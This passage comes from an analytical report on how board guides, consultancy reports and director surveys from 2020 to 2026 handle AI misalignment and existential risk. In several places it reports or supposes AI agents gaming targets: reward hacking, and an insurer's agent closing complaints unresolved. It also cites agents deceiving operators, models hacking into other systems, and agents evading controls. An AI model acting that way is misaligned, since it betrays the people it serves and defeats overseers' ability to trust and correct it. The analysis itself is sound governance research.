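The case is weaker for clients that build advanced AI or run critical systems, but the reports rarely distinguish these clients from others. An electricity company that followed the 2021 grid or the 2025 playbook would learn to protect itself from errors, attackers and lawsuits, but not to ask what its AI agents might do if they became much more capable.

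### Reports after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own, in Anthropic's case by hacking. By September, warnings that advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival were ordinary business news. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report (Veiga, 2026), describes the debate over whether this could happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

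After a security breach involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Irish branch of the accounting firm EY told clients that the incident did not suggest malicious intent but mattered beyond the breach itself. EY pointed to the challenge of "maintaining control" when capable systems meet obstacles or incentives that their developers did not foresee. This is close to how researchers describe the problem, because it attributes the cause to the system's response to its situation rather than to an attacker or a gradual loss of accuracy.

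EY also noted that when Hugging Face investigated an attack, safety rules reportedly limited how much some of the AI models it tried could help with the analysis. Few people had anticipated this problem. A company that relies on AI to investigate its AI may need to check beforehand that the models can be used for this work.

Finance chiefs could get a clearer explanation from the trade press. In *Why AI agents go rogue*, written for the website CFO Dive in October, Alexis (2026) introduces them to reward hacking, the researchers' term for a model finding a shortcut to its objective instead of doing the task as people intended. He quotes Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who attributes the evasion of controls to "relentless goal optimization". Alexis adds that the danger is greater when instructions are vague or when an agent has no safe way to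 stop at an obstacle. A finance chief can act on both points by asking for clear limits and for an agent that is allowed to give up. The article preserves the meaning of misalignment in a few paragraphs without using the terms "drift" or "insiders".

McKinsey returned to the subject on 22 November with *AI agents are gaining autonomy. Is governance keeping up?* (2026), a short post on who is accountable when an AI system acts. It recommends the firm's playbook, Isenberg's podcast and an article for boards, but mentions none of the year's incidents. The post only introduces older work, so it is weak evidence of what McKinsey's consultants were telling clients in private.

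Advisers have occasionally warned of the larger danger. Everest Group, which advises companies on technology and outsourcing, told clients that superintelligence offers great benefits but also presents "an ominous threat to society". *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026), published in the Wharton School's online magazine in September 2026, argues that AI could threaten humanity and that people can't rely on a handful of companies to prevent it. Wharton is a business school and doesn't install AI agents for clients, so the article is little evidence of what consultancies tell executives. Everest Group is the more telling exception because it sells advice to the same executives as McKinsey and BCG.

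## Guides written for directors

Guides written for directors can affect a board more directly than books or consultancy reports, because a chair can copy their questions into the next agenda. Since 2020, the World Economic Forum, directors' associations, consultancies, accountants, lawyers and recruiters have published such guides. Those compared here come mostly from the United States and Australia.

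### A module for every committee

The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for boards launched in January 2020, has an introduction, a glossary and 13 modules. Eight modules deal with strategy, including brand, customers, cybersecurity and staff. The others cover audit, ethics, governance, risk and directors' general duties. Each module explains its subject, sets out the board's responsibilities and suggests an agenda. The Forum said in its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), that it had spent a year on the toolkit with more than 100 companies and technology experts.

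Accenture, IBM, the Spanish bank BBVA, Saudi Aramco and the drinks company Suntory supplied fellows to write the guide, and Ana Rollán of BBVA led the project. The Australian Institute of Company Directors and the law firm Latham & Watkins also helped. These organisations sold AI, used it or advised companies about it, and none of the contributors specialised in the dangers of advanced AI.

The Forum's introduction names five concerns about AI: fairness, accountability, explicability, misuse and "unintended societal consequences". The last is broad enough to include losing control of a machine. Two pages later, the Forum tells directors that "we are many years away" from general artificial intelligence, which it describes as robots that think, respond and act like people. Many researchers would have agreed in 2019, when the Forum was writing. But a director would probably conclude, wrongly,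 that misalignment could wait too. An AI system can pursue the wrong goal without resembling a person.

The risk module warns that faulty models can cause misdiagnoses, injuries and deaths, and that the company may then face lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation. It also names risks to society, including misinformation, surveillance and insecure employment, but not loss of control. For its account of what goes wrong, the module cites the 2019 McKinsey article that traced AI risks to five "pain points", and it takes both of its European bank examples from the same article. The McKinsey article told readers that it covered only first-order consequences. The Forum repeated the examples without mentioning this limit, so directors had even less reason than McKinsey's readers to suspect that something was missing.

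The module begins with a passage on information technology from the 2009 King Report, a governance code from the Institute of Directors in Southern Africa. The passage advises risk committees to treat IT as a crucial part of their work, so the module in effect presents AI to them as a newer kind of IT risk. It advises the person preparing the board's first discussion to "separate the hype about AI risk from reality" but doesn't explain how. It also mentions an earlier Forum study in which 45% of IT executives expected a machine to sit on a company's board by 2025.

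The ethics module, which the Forum recommends to every director, comes closer to the researchers' concern. It warns that some systems make decisions nobody can predict, and that people may be unable to override a system that acts instantly, such as one flying an aircraft. Because the difficulty in overriding it is speed, a slower system or a better override switch would solve the problem, but researchers worry about a system that has a reason to prevent people from using the switch.

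According to the same module, the board should give employees direct and confidential access to an independent director, so that they can report unethical conduct without going through their managers. This would be valuable at an AI developer, where an engineer who believed a new model was dangerous would need such access if their manager wanted to release it.

A worksheet in the World Economic Forum's *Governance* module lists the decisions a company makes about AI, and the board records who oversees, approves and carries out each one. The module opens with the threat of "reputation-damaging outcomes" and lost brand value. Its reading list includes the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed. Directors who followed up that entry could have found the argument that the toolkit leaves out, but probably few did. AICD recommended the toolkit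 to its members in *Does your board have an ethical AI toolkit?* (2020) as a way to develop an ethical approach to AI.

### Drift, alignment and unsafe models

In September 2023, the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, published *AI and Board Governance*, written with a business group called the Data & Trust Alliance. The guide lists six risks: bias, results that nobody can explain, privacy breaches, security failures, misuse by criminals, and model drift. It doesn't mention the risk of extinction from AI, on which hundreds of experts had signed a statement nearly four months earlier.

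Of the six, drift is the closest to misalignment. NACD says that models keep changing as people use them and may begin to operate outside their intended use. This is doubtful for most commercial models, which do not change unless someone retrains or updates them. Like BCG's "goal drift", the term also implies that a system starts out working properly.

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) repeatedly uses "aligned" to describe AI that fits the company's values, ethics, purpose and mission. AI alignment researchers use the word to describe a system that is trying to do what people intended. The two meanings overlap, but a board could check for alignment in NACD's sense by comparing a project with the company's published values, without testing how the system behaves.

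The NACD guide warns that poor governance can waste capital on "an unsafe AI model that must be retrained or abandoned". The wasted money may well be the main loss for a retailer, but for a frontier developer, abandoning an unsafe model is the good outcome, and the board's most important job may be to make sure that it happens.

In its checklist, NACD tells directors to find out which parts of the business use AI, whether employees use public tools without permission, who reports to the board, which committee is responsible, and what framework the company uses to test its models. It also tells them to ask whether the company builds or buys its AI, but gives the same advice in either case. NACD mentions OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic only as sources of models.

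In October 2024, a commission of directors, investors and other specialists convened by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*. The report covers technology in general and makes ten recommendations. It tells directors to ask, for example, whether the company's risk system includes the danger of losing public trust, and which decisions about values must come to the board. David Kenny, a director of the audience-measurement company Nielsen, and Nora Denzel, a director of the chip designer AMD, published a summary of the report.

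One of its recommendations would help with misalignment, which the commission doesn't discuss. Boards usually review projects above a certain cost. Kenny and Denzel point out that trials of new technology often cost far less, and suggest that boards give more weight to legal, strategic and reputational effects. Suppose a board reviews only projects over $5 million. It wouldn't review an $80,000 trial of an AI agent, even if the trial gave the agent access to the company's payments.

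The commission also recommends "blue sky" conversations, in which directors ignore present limits and explore what might happen. This resembles the scenario analysis that Michael Power recommended. The commission mainly wants boards to use these conversations to imagine new business, and several of its members stressed that taking no technology risk was itself a risk. A board could easily use the same conversations to imagine an AI system that its managers could not stop.

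NACD's next guide, *Implementing AI Governance* (2025), was more practical. In it, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen divide the board's work into strategy, capital allocation, risk and technological competence. They name four new risks of AI bought from other companies: unpredictable performance, opaque decisions, biased or sensitive training data, and unclear ownership of the system's output. They also advise managers to express AI risks in economic terms, which works for harms the company would pay for but leaves out most of the damage from other harms.

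They suggest measuring AI risk by the number of outside tools in use, the number that nobody authorised, total spending on them, and the share of that spending that goes to the three largest suppliers. None of these measures would show whether a tool had done anything wrong. The insurer whose agent closed complaints without dealing with them could report excellent figures on all four. Power's theory predicts guidance that lets a company document its controls thoroughly without learning whether they work.

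In their 2025 guide, Sandlin and colleagues explain to directors how to stop a project, but the reasons they give are mostly financial. They recommend deciding explicitly whether to continue each trial, and they count a reluctance to end underperforming trials as a warning sign. They suggest that putting 15% to 25% of trials into full use is realistic. They offer no comparable rule for a profitable trial in which the AI agent has misled its operators. In their training example, which also concerns the company's liability, directors at one company rehearsed their response to a lawsuit over discrimination by AI.

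The guide warns against "circular governance", in which the people under supervision decide how the supervision works. The warning is about managers, but it also applies to an AI agent that reports on its own work.

### Five signals from a safety report

*Five AI risk signals boards can't afford to miss* (2026), a short AICD article by Nelson, an adviser to boards, is an especially clear example of a warning being left out of guidance for directors. It is based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses loss of control at length and sets out the conditions for it. Nelson chose the five findings she thought most relevant to boards and did not include loss of control.

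| Signal | Evidence Nelson reports | What directors should find out |
|---|---|---|
| People can't recognise fakes | Listeners took AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time | Which payments still depend on recognising someone |
| AI speeds up cyberattacks | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the software flaws | Whether the company can repair flaws fast enough |
| AI raises productivity | Gains of 15% to 30% in real-world trials | Whether errors and rework are rising too |
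| Companies depend on a few suppliers | 64.5% of notable models in 2024 came from the United States | What happens if a supplier changes its terms |
| AI influences decisions | People trust its answers too readily | Where it affects hiring and promotion |

Nelson says she expresses each signal in "familiar governance terms": controls, exposure, dependence and how often the board reviews a subject. Translation theory would predict this, but it doesn't fully explain why loss of control was left out, because boards are already familiar with one of the safety report's conditions for it, an AI system's access and permissions. Nelson could have told directors to find out which critical systems an AI agent can reach and who can disconnect it.

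Nelson's closing advice is for boards to set "clear autonomy boundaries" for AI and to receive quarterly reports on incidents and near misses. Both measures would help with a misaligned agent, although she does not warn directors about that risk. The omission may have been sensible, because a company that still approves payments when the caller sounds like the finance director has an urgent problem that it can solve within a week.

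Joe Longo, who chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, spoke at AICD's annual summit in Sydney eight days before the article appeared. In *It's tough being a director* (2026), he said the law expects directors to take considered risks despite great uncertainty, not to be "oracles or soothsayers". This is a useful standard for extreme AI risks, which nobody can forecast with confidence. Under it, the directors of an AI developer would not have to predict whether a catastrophe will happen, but they could hardly claim to have considered a risk they had never discussed.

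The summit's other advice on AI was more ordinary. According to AICD's *#AGS26 highlights*, one speaker warned that people with grievances now use AI to write complaints in legal-sounding language, which makes the complaints hard to manage. A few days later, AICD and The Ethics Centre published a new guide to ethical decisions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in its *Boardroom Brief week commencing 18 May 2026* (2026) that the guide put AI on the board's agenda.

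Gilbert + Tobin's *Boardroom Brief week commencing 27 April 2026* (2026) discusses how "Mythos-class" systems, a more dangerous kind of AI named after an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, were changing cyber security risk. Hacking ability could help an AI system escape human control. For most companies, however, the immediate danger is that a criminal will use such a system against them, so the firm was right to begin with that danger.

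### Advice that resembles the adviser's business

Egon Zehnder, which recruits executives and directors, tells boards that AI requires "a forward-looking talent strategy" (2025). The accounting firm EY recommends outside assessments of AI systems, a service that accounting firms can sell, and supports the advice with a paper on AI assessments that it wrote with an accountants' association. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) lists the firm's head of AI assurance among the people for directors to contact. Advisers may be warning about problems they can sell remedies for, or they may just be writing about what they know. These examples fit both explanations equally well.

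PwC gives directors six actions:

1. Treat AI as a transformation of the business and not as a technology project.
2. Agree where the company should lead, lag or leave the market.
3. Guide the changes in staff and culture.
4. Help the company adjust to employees working alongside AI agents.
5. Supervise AI's risks and the "controls that let AI scale".
6. Check what AI achieves and what dangers it creates.

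The fifth action presents controls as a means of expanding the use of AI. They often are, since a bank that can supervise its AI agents can safely use more of them, but a board also needs controls that may prevent a system from expanding at all. PwC does advise managers to prioritize high-risk uses, build in controls from the start and report serious incidents to the board. In the full report, it says the long-term effect of AI depends less on the tools than on how efficiently companies redesign themselves around them. In an earlier list of six areas, published as *How Boards Can Effectively Oversee AI to Drive Value and Responsible Use*, PwC likewise asked directors to encourage experimentation.

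EY's *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* (2026) gives more attention to how AI systems behave. It advises directors to make sure the company tests for "unintended behaviors" before it uses a system widely. It recommends outside assessments and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These are good tests for misalignment, and an independent assessor doesn't have to believe what the system reports about itself. But the guide's examples are false information, bias, careless work and wrongful arrests, so a director would take "unintended behaviors" to mean mistakes and might not ask the testers to look for anything else.

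EY drew on conversations with 19 people who oversee shareholder voting at large investors, which together manage $45 trillion. Just over half of them worried that replacing junior staff with AI would leave companies short of experienced people later, so EY made entry-level jobs one of its three main themes. Investors can influence what a guide covers, and EY might have given loss of control similar attention if they had asked about it.

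Commercial interest cannot explain all the omissions, because NACD doesn't install AI for clients and its guides leave out much the same things as guides from firms that do. Directors also help to write this advice. The accounting firm KPMG relied on a steering committee of directors, who together sit on more than 25 company boards, for its *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026). Such directors know what a board can use, but they are also likely to raise problems their boards have already faced, and none of those boards will have faced a loss of control over advanced AI.

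*The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, a post from the NC State ERM Initiative, a university centre for enterprise risk management, also bases its advice on executives' own opinions. It tells boards to watch cybersecurity and data, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing operations, and a shortage of skilled staff. The centre and the consultancy Protiviti took these categories from a survey of executives. Directors who follow the advice will learn what their peers worry about, but not necessarily which risks they themselves have overlooked.

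### When "existential" means the company

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, for which the firm interviewed directors from 75 boards, says that AI's implications "could be existential to companies". It means that a company could lose its business to a competitor by adopting AI too slowly or in the wrong way, whereas the researchers use "existential risk" to mean a danger to humanity.

McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks* reports on a panel that McKinsey and NACD held for directors and security chiefs in 2026. Manjula Talreja, who sits on the boards of several technology companies, says that the questions boards ask about AI concern "the existence of your company", and gives the example of a bookshop chain that faced online competition. Guy Gecht, who chairs Logitech's board, says the board must ensure that the company moves fast enough to benefit from AI, with clear limits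 where failure would be unacceptable.

Executives called competitors an existential threat long before anyone asked boards about superintelligence, and for a bookshop the description was accurate. McKinsey may therefore not have taken the word "existential" from AI researchers and changed its meaning. But a danger to humanity from advanced AI is a reason to go slowly, test more and perhaps stop, while a danger to the company from falling behind is a reason to hurry.

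Several other advisers make the second argument without using the word. EY asks boards to reconsider their risk appetite to allow for "the risk of not moving boldly enough". The finance professor Michelle Lowry says in *AI Risks*, an article from the recruitment firm Korn Ferry, that boards tend to think about the risks of acting and neglect "the risk of inaction".

The arithmetic behind this advice is sound for an ordinary business. Suppose a retailer would gain $10 million from an AI project if it works and lose $40 million if it fails. If the retailer loses nothing by waiting, the project is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 20%. If waiting would cost it $10 million in lost customers, that threshold rises to 40%. Directors who ignored the cost of waiting would reject some projects they should approve.

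The same calculation gives an alarming result for the hypothetical AI developer described earlier, whose project would either earn $1 billion or cause a $10 trillion disaster. When waiting cost nothing, the project was worthwhile for shareholders up to about a 9% chance of disaster. But if the directors believe the company will certainly fail if it waits, shareholders would lose their $10 billion by waiting just as they would in a disaster, so the project is worthwhile for them at any chance of disaster below 100%. For society, the limit is about 0.1%, even counting the loss of the company.

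Neither McKinsey nor EY recommends anything like this, and both were writing mainly for companies that could not cause such a disaster. Directors of an AI developer might still apply the advice to their own company. If each developer believes that slowing down would ruin its business because rivals will continue, every board has a reason to approve projects that all the boards might prefer nobody attempted.

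McKinsey adapts its advice to four types of company, defined by whether they want AI to create new business or improve the existing one, and whether they use it widely or selectively. "Business pioneers" put AI at the centre of their strategy, a description that probably fits frontier developers. McKinsey tells the boards of pioneers to watch data privacy, cybersecurity, regulation and intellectual property. It also tells them to ask whether the market is large enough and whether the company has the people to manage environmental, regulatory, legal and reputational risks, but it doesn't suggest asking whether they could control what they are building.

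McKinsey advises boards of all four types to approve a written policy that specifies when a person must sign off an AI system's decisions, which incidents must be reported to directors, and how quickly. It also suggests that boards track how often people override the system. A very low rate could mean that the system is reliable or that employees have stopped checking it, so directors would need to ask which.

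### Agents and delegated authority

By 2026, some advisers were describing AI agents as workers to whom a board delegates authority. A KPMG paper on agents says that AI is moving "from advisor to actor". It says directors should ask whether a company has clearly defined what its agents may do, and whether its controls can check the agents' actions in practice. The second question protects better against misalignment, because an agent can stay within its formal authority and still do something nobody wanted.

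An April article by the World Economic Forum (2026) makes the opposite choice. Its advice that boards give up "the illusion of total control" and design constraints instead resembles the researchers' warning, but the Forum then says the real risk lies in how boards set the limits of delegation, "not in system behaviour". Setting limits is a board's job, and it reduces the harm from any agent, whatever its goal. But directors who believed that behaviour was not the problem would have little reason to ask how an agent acts inside its limits. The insurer's agent, for example, had permission to close complaints, so closing them was within its limits.

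Rich Isenberg, the McKinsey partner who moderated the panel with NACD, came closer to the researchers' meaning. He compares an agent to a two-year-old asked to walk down a hallway and stop at the door. The child does what you asked, "but not exactly how you wanted", drawing on the walls and knocking over a table along the way. Isenberg adds that technology departments tend to assume a system is fine if it is running, but a company needs to know when an agent is "doing the wrong thing" before the problem spreads.

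This describes misalignment accurately and gives directors something to ask about. By the usual three questions, then, Isenberg's comments incorporate the concern, though only for simple agents. He uses the example of the child to explain why an agent that approves invoices needs more controls than one that reads a calendar, so permissions are his main remedy. He doesn't say how a company would discover that an agent was doing the wrong thing if the agent's reports looked normal.

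Directors have occasionally received other warnings about larger dangers. Fortune (2024) reported a suggestion that directors and managers discuss whether AI will do good in the world, is "a danger to world order", or falls somewhere in between, and whether to use it at all. The quoted phrase may refer to political disorder rather than human extinction, but the last question allows directors to decide against using AI. The article connected the need for agreement to the dispute a few weeks earlier between OpenAI's board and its chief executive. More recently, in Korn Ferry's *AI's Risk-Reward Reckoning Hits the Boardroom*, experts advised directors to keep checking whether AI's benefits still justify its dangers as the technology becomes more valuable and possibly riskier. That check could cover almost any harm, but the advice does not refer specifically to loss of control.

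### How the guides compare

The verdicts below use the same test as those for books. The entry for PwC covers its six actions and main conclusions. McKinsey's article mentions an "existential" threat to companies, which does not count as a mention of existential risk from AI.

| Guide | Misalignment | Existential risk | What a board could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum toolkit (2020) | Diluted | Left out | A confidential route from employees to an independent director |
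| NACD's first AI guide (2023) | Diluted | Left out | A checklist of where the company uses AI |
| NACD's commission (2024) | Left out | Left out | Review of cheap but risky trials |
| Sandlin and colleagues (2025) | Left out | Left out | A map of AI tools and the data they can reach |
| EY (January 2026) | Diluted | Left out | Outside tests for unintended behaviour |
| Nelson (March 2026) | Left out | Left out | Limits on autonomy; reports of near misses |
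| McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* | Left out | Left out | Rules for human approval and for reporting incidents |
| McKinsey and NACD's panel (2026) | Absorbed, for simple agents | Left out | Stronger controls for agents with more authority |
| PwC (July 2026) | Left out | Left out | Early controls on high-risk uses |

None of these texts includes separate advice for the board of a company that trains frontier models. Those with a known publication date all appeared before August 2026, so they cannot show whether that summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems, changed what advisers tell directors.

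Director guides cover existential risk less than the business books do, where even Hoffman and Mollick, who preferred other subjects, explained it to their readers. The difference probably comes more from format than from opinion. An author can describe a danger and admit to having no solution, but a guide has to end in questions and actions, so its writers tend to leave out whatever doesn't lead to any.

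### Whether a guide for deployers should be narrow

There is a good case that these writers chose correctly. Most directors sit on the boards of companies that buy AI, and the guides give them many useful things to do. A company that followed NACD's checklist would know which AI systems it had, and it needs to know that before it can control them. The four-step playbook for boards from EqualAI (2026), a non-profit organisation, is open about its limits and says it covers risks "arising from use of AI". It refers directors to a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

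Board agendas are also crowded. EY observes that they keep growing and that directors cannot cope simply by adding meetings. Some directors might stop reading a guide for supermarkets if it spent a page on human extinction.

This argument justifies leaving existential risk out of a guide for supermarkets, but not giving every company the same guide. The World Economic Forum included separate modules on brand and sustainable development, and McKinsey wrote separate questions for four types of company. Either could have added a page for boards whose companies develop advanced AI or let it operate critical systems. Even one sentence telling those directors that the guide was not enough for them, and where to find more, would have helped.

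The argument also doesn't cover misalignment, which can harm any company that gives an AI agent a target. Directors could learn about it without a new framework. Gecht told the panel that after another company's faulty software update caused a worldwide failure in 2024, he asked his fellow directors on two boards how they could avoid the same thing, which led to a review of their crisis plans. Directors could ask the same question whenever another company reports that an AI agent has deceived its operators or ignored an instruction to stop.

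## Surveys of directors and chief executives

Guides show what advisers wanted directors to hear. The nearest evidence of what directors took in comes from surveys that accounting firms, insurance brokers, law firms and directors' associations run regularly. The results give a fair idea of how prepared directors feel to oversee AI, but are much less informative about whether directors fear losing control of it, partly because of how the sponsors word the questions.

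### What directors told PwC in 2026

PwC surveyed about 600 directors of American public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September. When asked which skills their board as a whole needed to strengthen, 71% named AI. PwC's summary of the results, *Governing what's next* (2026), adds that this was more than twice the share for any other skill. In its August guide for boards, PwC described the 71% as directors who think AI is the skill "most in need of strengthening". But the question allowed up to three answers, so some of them may have thought another skill more urgent.

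Directors seem less concerned about the gap when they recruit. When asked about their next candidate, 81% said that fitting the board's culture was very important, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because a board can fill some gaps with briefings and outside experts.

PwC also asked directors which AI risks most concerned them as overseers, again allowing up to three answers. Of the 561 who replied, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% chose large investments without clear returns, and 35% chose relying so much on AI that human judgement weakens. No more than 35% chose any other answer.

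The worry about human judgement is closest to the researchers' concern, because people who stop checking an AI agent's work won't notice if it pursues the wrong goal. But a director could equally have chosen that answer while thinking of an analyst who copies a chatbot's mistakes. PwC quoted some of the results in August, so the directors had answered before warnings about losing control of AI became common in business news in September.

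Directors' fears also depend on what managers put in the board papers, and few directors rate those papers highly. Only 31% rated the information they receive on employees' readiness for AI as good or excellent, compared with 25% for AI investments and their returns, and 18% for measures that link AI's results and risks to business performance. PwC suggests better measures, including the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and independent assessment, and the number of serious incidents that reach senior managers.

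A year earlier, about two-thirds of directors in PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) had agreed at least somewhat that managers gave the board sufficient information on how the company handled AI risks, though only 19% agreed "very much". This more favourable result does not necessarily mean that board papers later got worse, since "sufficient" is a lower standard than "good".

### Brokers, accountants and lawyers

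The insurance broker WTW and a law firm jointly survey directors and senior managers around the world. Willis (2026), part of WTW, reported in June that 56% of the 975 respondents to the latest survey considered AI a very or extremely important risk, up five percentage points in a year. In North America the figure was 71%.

The North American figure is based on only about 127 people, or 13% of the respondents, according to Business Insurance's *Geopolitics, AI named by directors and officers as emerging risks*. Even if Willis had picked them at random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 63% to 79%. The published numbers imply about 54% for the rest of the world. Also, 36% of respondents worked for small companies, with revenue below $50 million.

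Willis found that respondents' main worries about AI were errors and misinformation (50%), fraud that uses AI (40%) and a strategic failure to adopt AI (38%). Consultancies had also warned boards about this last risk. Only 55% of respondents thought their board members had the skills to oversee AI. In *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, WTW's July chapter on AI, Ruiz (2026) concludes that many boards lack both skills and "insurance readiness".

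In November, *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reported that boards surveyed by the accounting firm BDO expected their most significant challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology. It is hard to know what directors meant by this, since different directors could have been thinking of faster competitors, new regulations, or AI systems that were becoming too capable for the company's controls.

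Diligent, which sells software to boards, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini surveyed about 200 general counsel and other senior lawyers. *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the lawyers rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at an average of 2.9 out of 5, with many choosing the midpoint. Of those surveyed, 41% said their organisation did not yet have a basic framework for governing AI, including 14% with no formal approach.

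Only 23% of the lawyers said their teams regularly briefed the board or senior leadership on AI risks. Lawyers whose teams never do may have little idea what their directors understand, and the midpoint is a natural choice for someone who is unsure. The score also mostly reflects private companies, since only 28% of respondents, or about 56 people, worked for public ones.

The share of lawyers who named AI among their organisation's leading risks rose from 39% to 49% in one quarter. The year's incidents with AI agents may well have caused the rise. But if each survey had about 200 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly ten points, so the rise is barely distinguishable from chance.

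### Sponsors and self-ratings

These surveys all found that boards know too little about AI, and surveys by other sponsors found much the same. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites an NACD figure that only 17% of boards have a plan for educating directors about AI. Fair Play Talks reports that 80% of chief executives polled for Dataiku, an AI software company, thought their jobs would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed.

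The sponsors' businesses make this agreement less impressive.

| Sponsor | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 71% say their board needs stronger AI skills | Advice on AI and checks of AI systems |
| Willis | Only 55% say their board has the skills to oversee AI | Liability insurance for directors |
| Diligent | Boards score 2.9 out of 5 for readiness | Software for boards |
| Wilson Sonsini | Only 23% of legal teams regularly brief the board or senior leaders | Legal advice |
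| NACD | Only 17% have an AI education plan for directors | Director training and certificates |
| Dataiku | 80% of chief executives fear for their jobs if AI plans fail | AI software |

In every row, the finding would help sell the product. Diligent (2026) published results from a different survey of directors under a banner for its "AI Board Member", which it promises will let directors enter a meeting "knowing nothing was missed". The findings may still be correct, since a company can only keep selling a product to people who have the problem it addresses. One PwC result also goes against the firm's interests, because PwC sells help with AI projects and 44% of its respondents worried about spending heavily on AI without clear returns.

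Self-ratings pose a different problem, because people tend to think well of groups they belong to. In autumn 2025, PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, asked 524 senior executives of public companies to rate their boards. Their *Board effectiveness* (2026) shows how much the answers depended on the executive's position.

| Executive's contact with the board | Rated the board good or excellent |
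|---|---|
| Is a member of it | 95% |
| Attends every meeting | 71% |
| Attends most meetings | 45% |
| Attends some meetings | 26% |
| Has the least contact | 17% |

PwC and The Conference Board suggest that executives who see more of the board understand its difficulties better. This may explain why the ratings rise with attendance, but it doesn't easily explain the 24-point gap between board members and non-members who attend every meeting. Both groups hear the same discussions, but only the members are rating themselves. The non-member group is also small. Morrison (2026), in *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness*, puts those who attend every meeting at 10% of the sample, or about 50 people.

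If directors are equally generous in rating their knowledge of AI, the skills gap is larger than the surveys suggest. A question's wording can also affect the answers as much as directors' knowledge does. Willis's 55% figure was for having the "necessary skills and knowledge", but Axios cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI. The two surveys covered different people, and a generous director could give both answers about the same board.

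### How often boards discuss AI

Directors' answers about what their board has done should be more reliable than their answers about how good it is. In 2023, 95% of the directors surveyed by NACD expected AI to affect their business within a year, but only 28% said their board regularly discussed it. NACD (2025) surveyed more than 200 members who sat on public company boards, and more than 62% said their board set aside agenda time for AI.

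Boards almost certainly discussed AI more in 2025 than in 2023, as most large companies began to use it. The figures don't measure how much more, because a board that spent one hour on AI in a year would count towards the 62% but probably not the 28%. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (Protiviti and BoardProspects, March 2026) used a stricter question and found a lower figure, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

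Protiviti and BoardProspects report that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI earn significantly higher returns from it. They present this as a reason to put AI on every agenda. An equally plausible explanation is that boards talk more about AI when the company has invested heavily in it and has good results to discuss.

Boards that discuss AI don't always adopt rules for it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* cites a Diligent survey in which 22% of public company directors said their board had adopted formal policies on governing or overseeing AI. The figures for agenda time also don't show what directors discussed. A board would give the same answer whether it spent an hour on the price of chatbot licences or on who can shut down an AI agent.

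The directors surveyed by Corporate Board Member and Diligent before the start of 2026 ranked a sharp downturn in the American economy, rather than AI, as the greatest threat to growth. Economic volatility also came first in NACD's *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* (2025), where more than 30% of directors expected a recession. NACD says this work draws on a survey of "more than 24,000 NACD members", but that is roughly its entire membership, so far fewer people probably answered.

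### The Yale poll on the destruction of humanity

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, asked chief executives at a summit he runs whether AI could destroy humanity. He gave the results only to CNN, whose *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reported that 42% thought AI had the potential to do so five to ten years from then. Sonnenfeld called this "pretty dark and alarming". Fortune (2023) divided the 42% into 34% who said it could happen within ten years and 8% who said it could take as little as five. Futurism added that the other 58% said they were "not worried".

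The sample was 119 chief executives, so the 42% were about 50 people. The respondents attended an online university event on current issues by invitation, and executives who accept such invitations may follow AI news more closely than their peers. They included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, which helped the story spread, but nobody published individual answers.

The word "potential" makes the answers hard to interpret. An executive who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could agree that AI had the potential to destroy humanity, and so could one who put it at one in two. Executives who answered "not worried" could also have thought the disaster possible. The poll is good evidence that a substantial group of business leaders had heard the warning and did not reject it. It does not show how likely they thought the disaster was, or whether any of them mentioned it to their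 boards.

A poll from the previous month gives a very different impression. Fortune (2023) questioned the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies between 1 and 10 May, and very few saw technological change as a top worry. They worried about labour shortages, inflation and a possible recession. Hundreds of AI experts signed their public statement about extinction between the two polls, and the publicity may have changed some opinions.

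Both results could occur without anyone changing their mind, because a chief executive can think that recession is the company's most pressing problem this year and also that AI might destroy humanity within ten years. A survey in which respondents name only their biggest worry will record the concern about recession and miss the one about AI.

The executives answered the Yale poll more than three years ago, before most companies had any AI agents and well before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed a lot in either direction.

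### Answers that were not on the list

PwC printed the full questionnaire with its 2025 results, which makes it possible to check what directors could have said. The firm asked 567 of them for their "top concern about AI and GenAI at your company" and allowed one answer. (GenAI is short for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.)

| Answer offered | Share |
|---|---|
| Keeping pace with developments | 43% |
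| Managing responsible use and its risks | 22% |
| Cybersecurity, privacy and similar risks | 19% |
| Laws and regulations | 3% |
| Training employees | 3% |
| Relying too much on AI for decisions or judgement | 2% |
| Job losses | 1% |
| Relying too much on AI's results | 1% |
| Another concern, or unsure | 5% |

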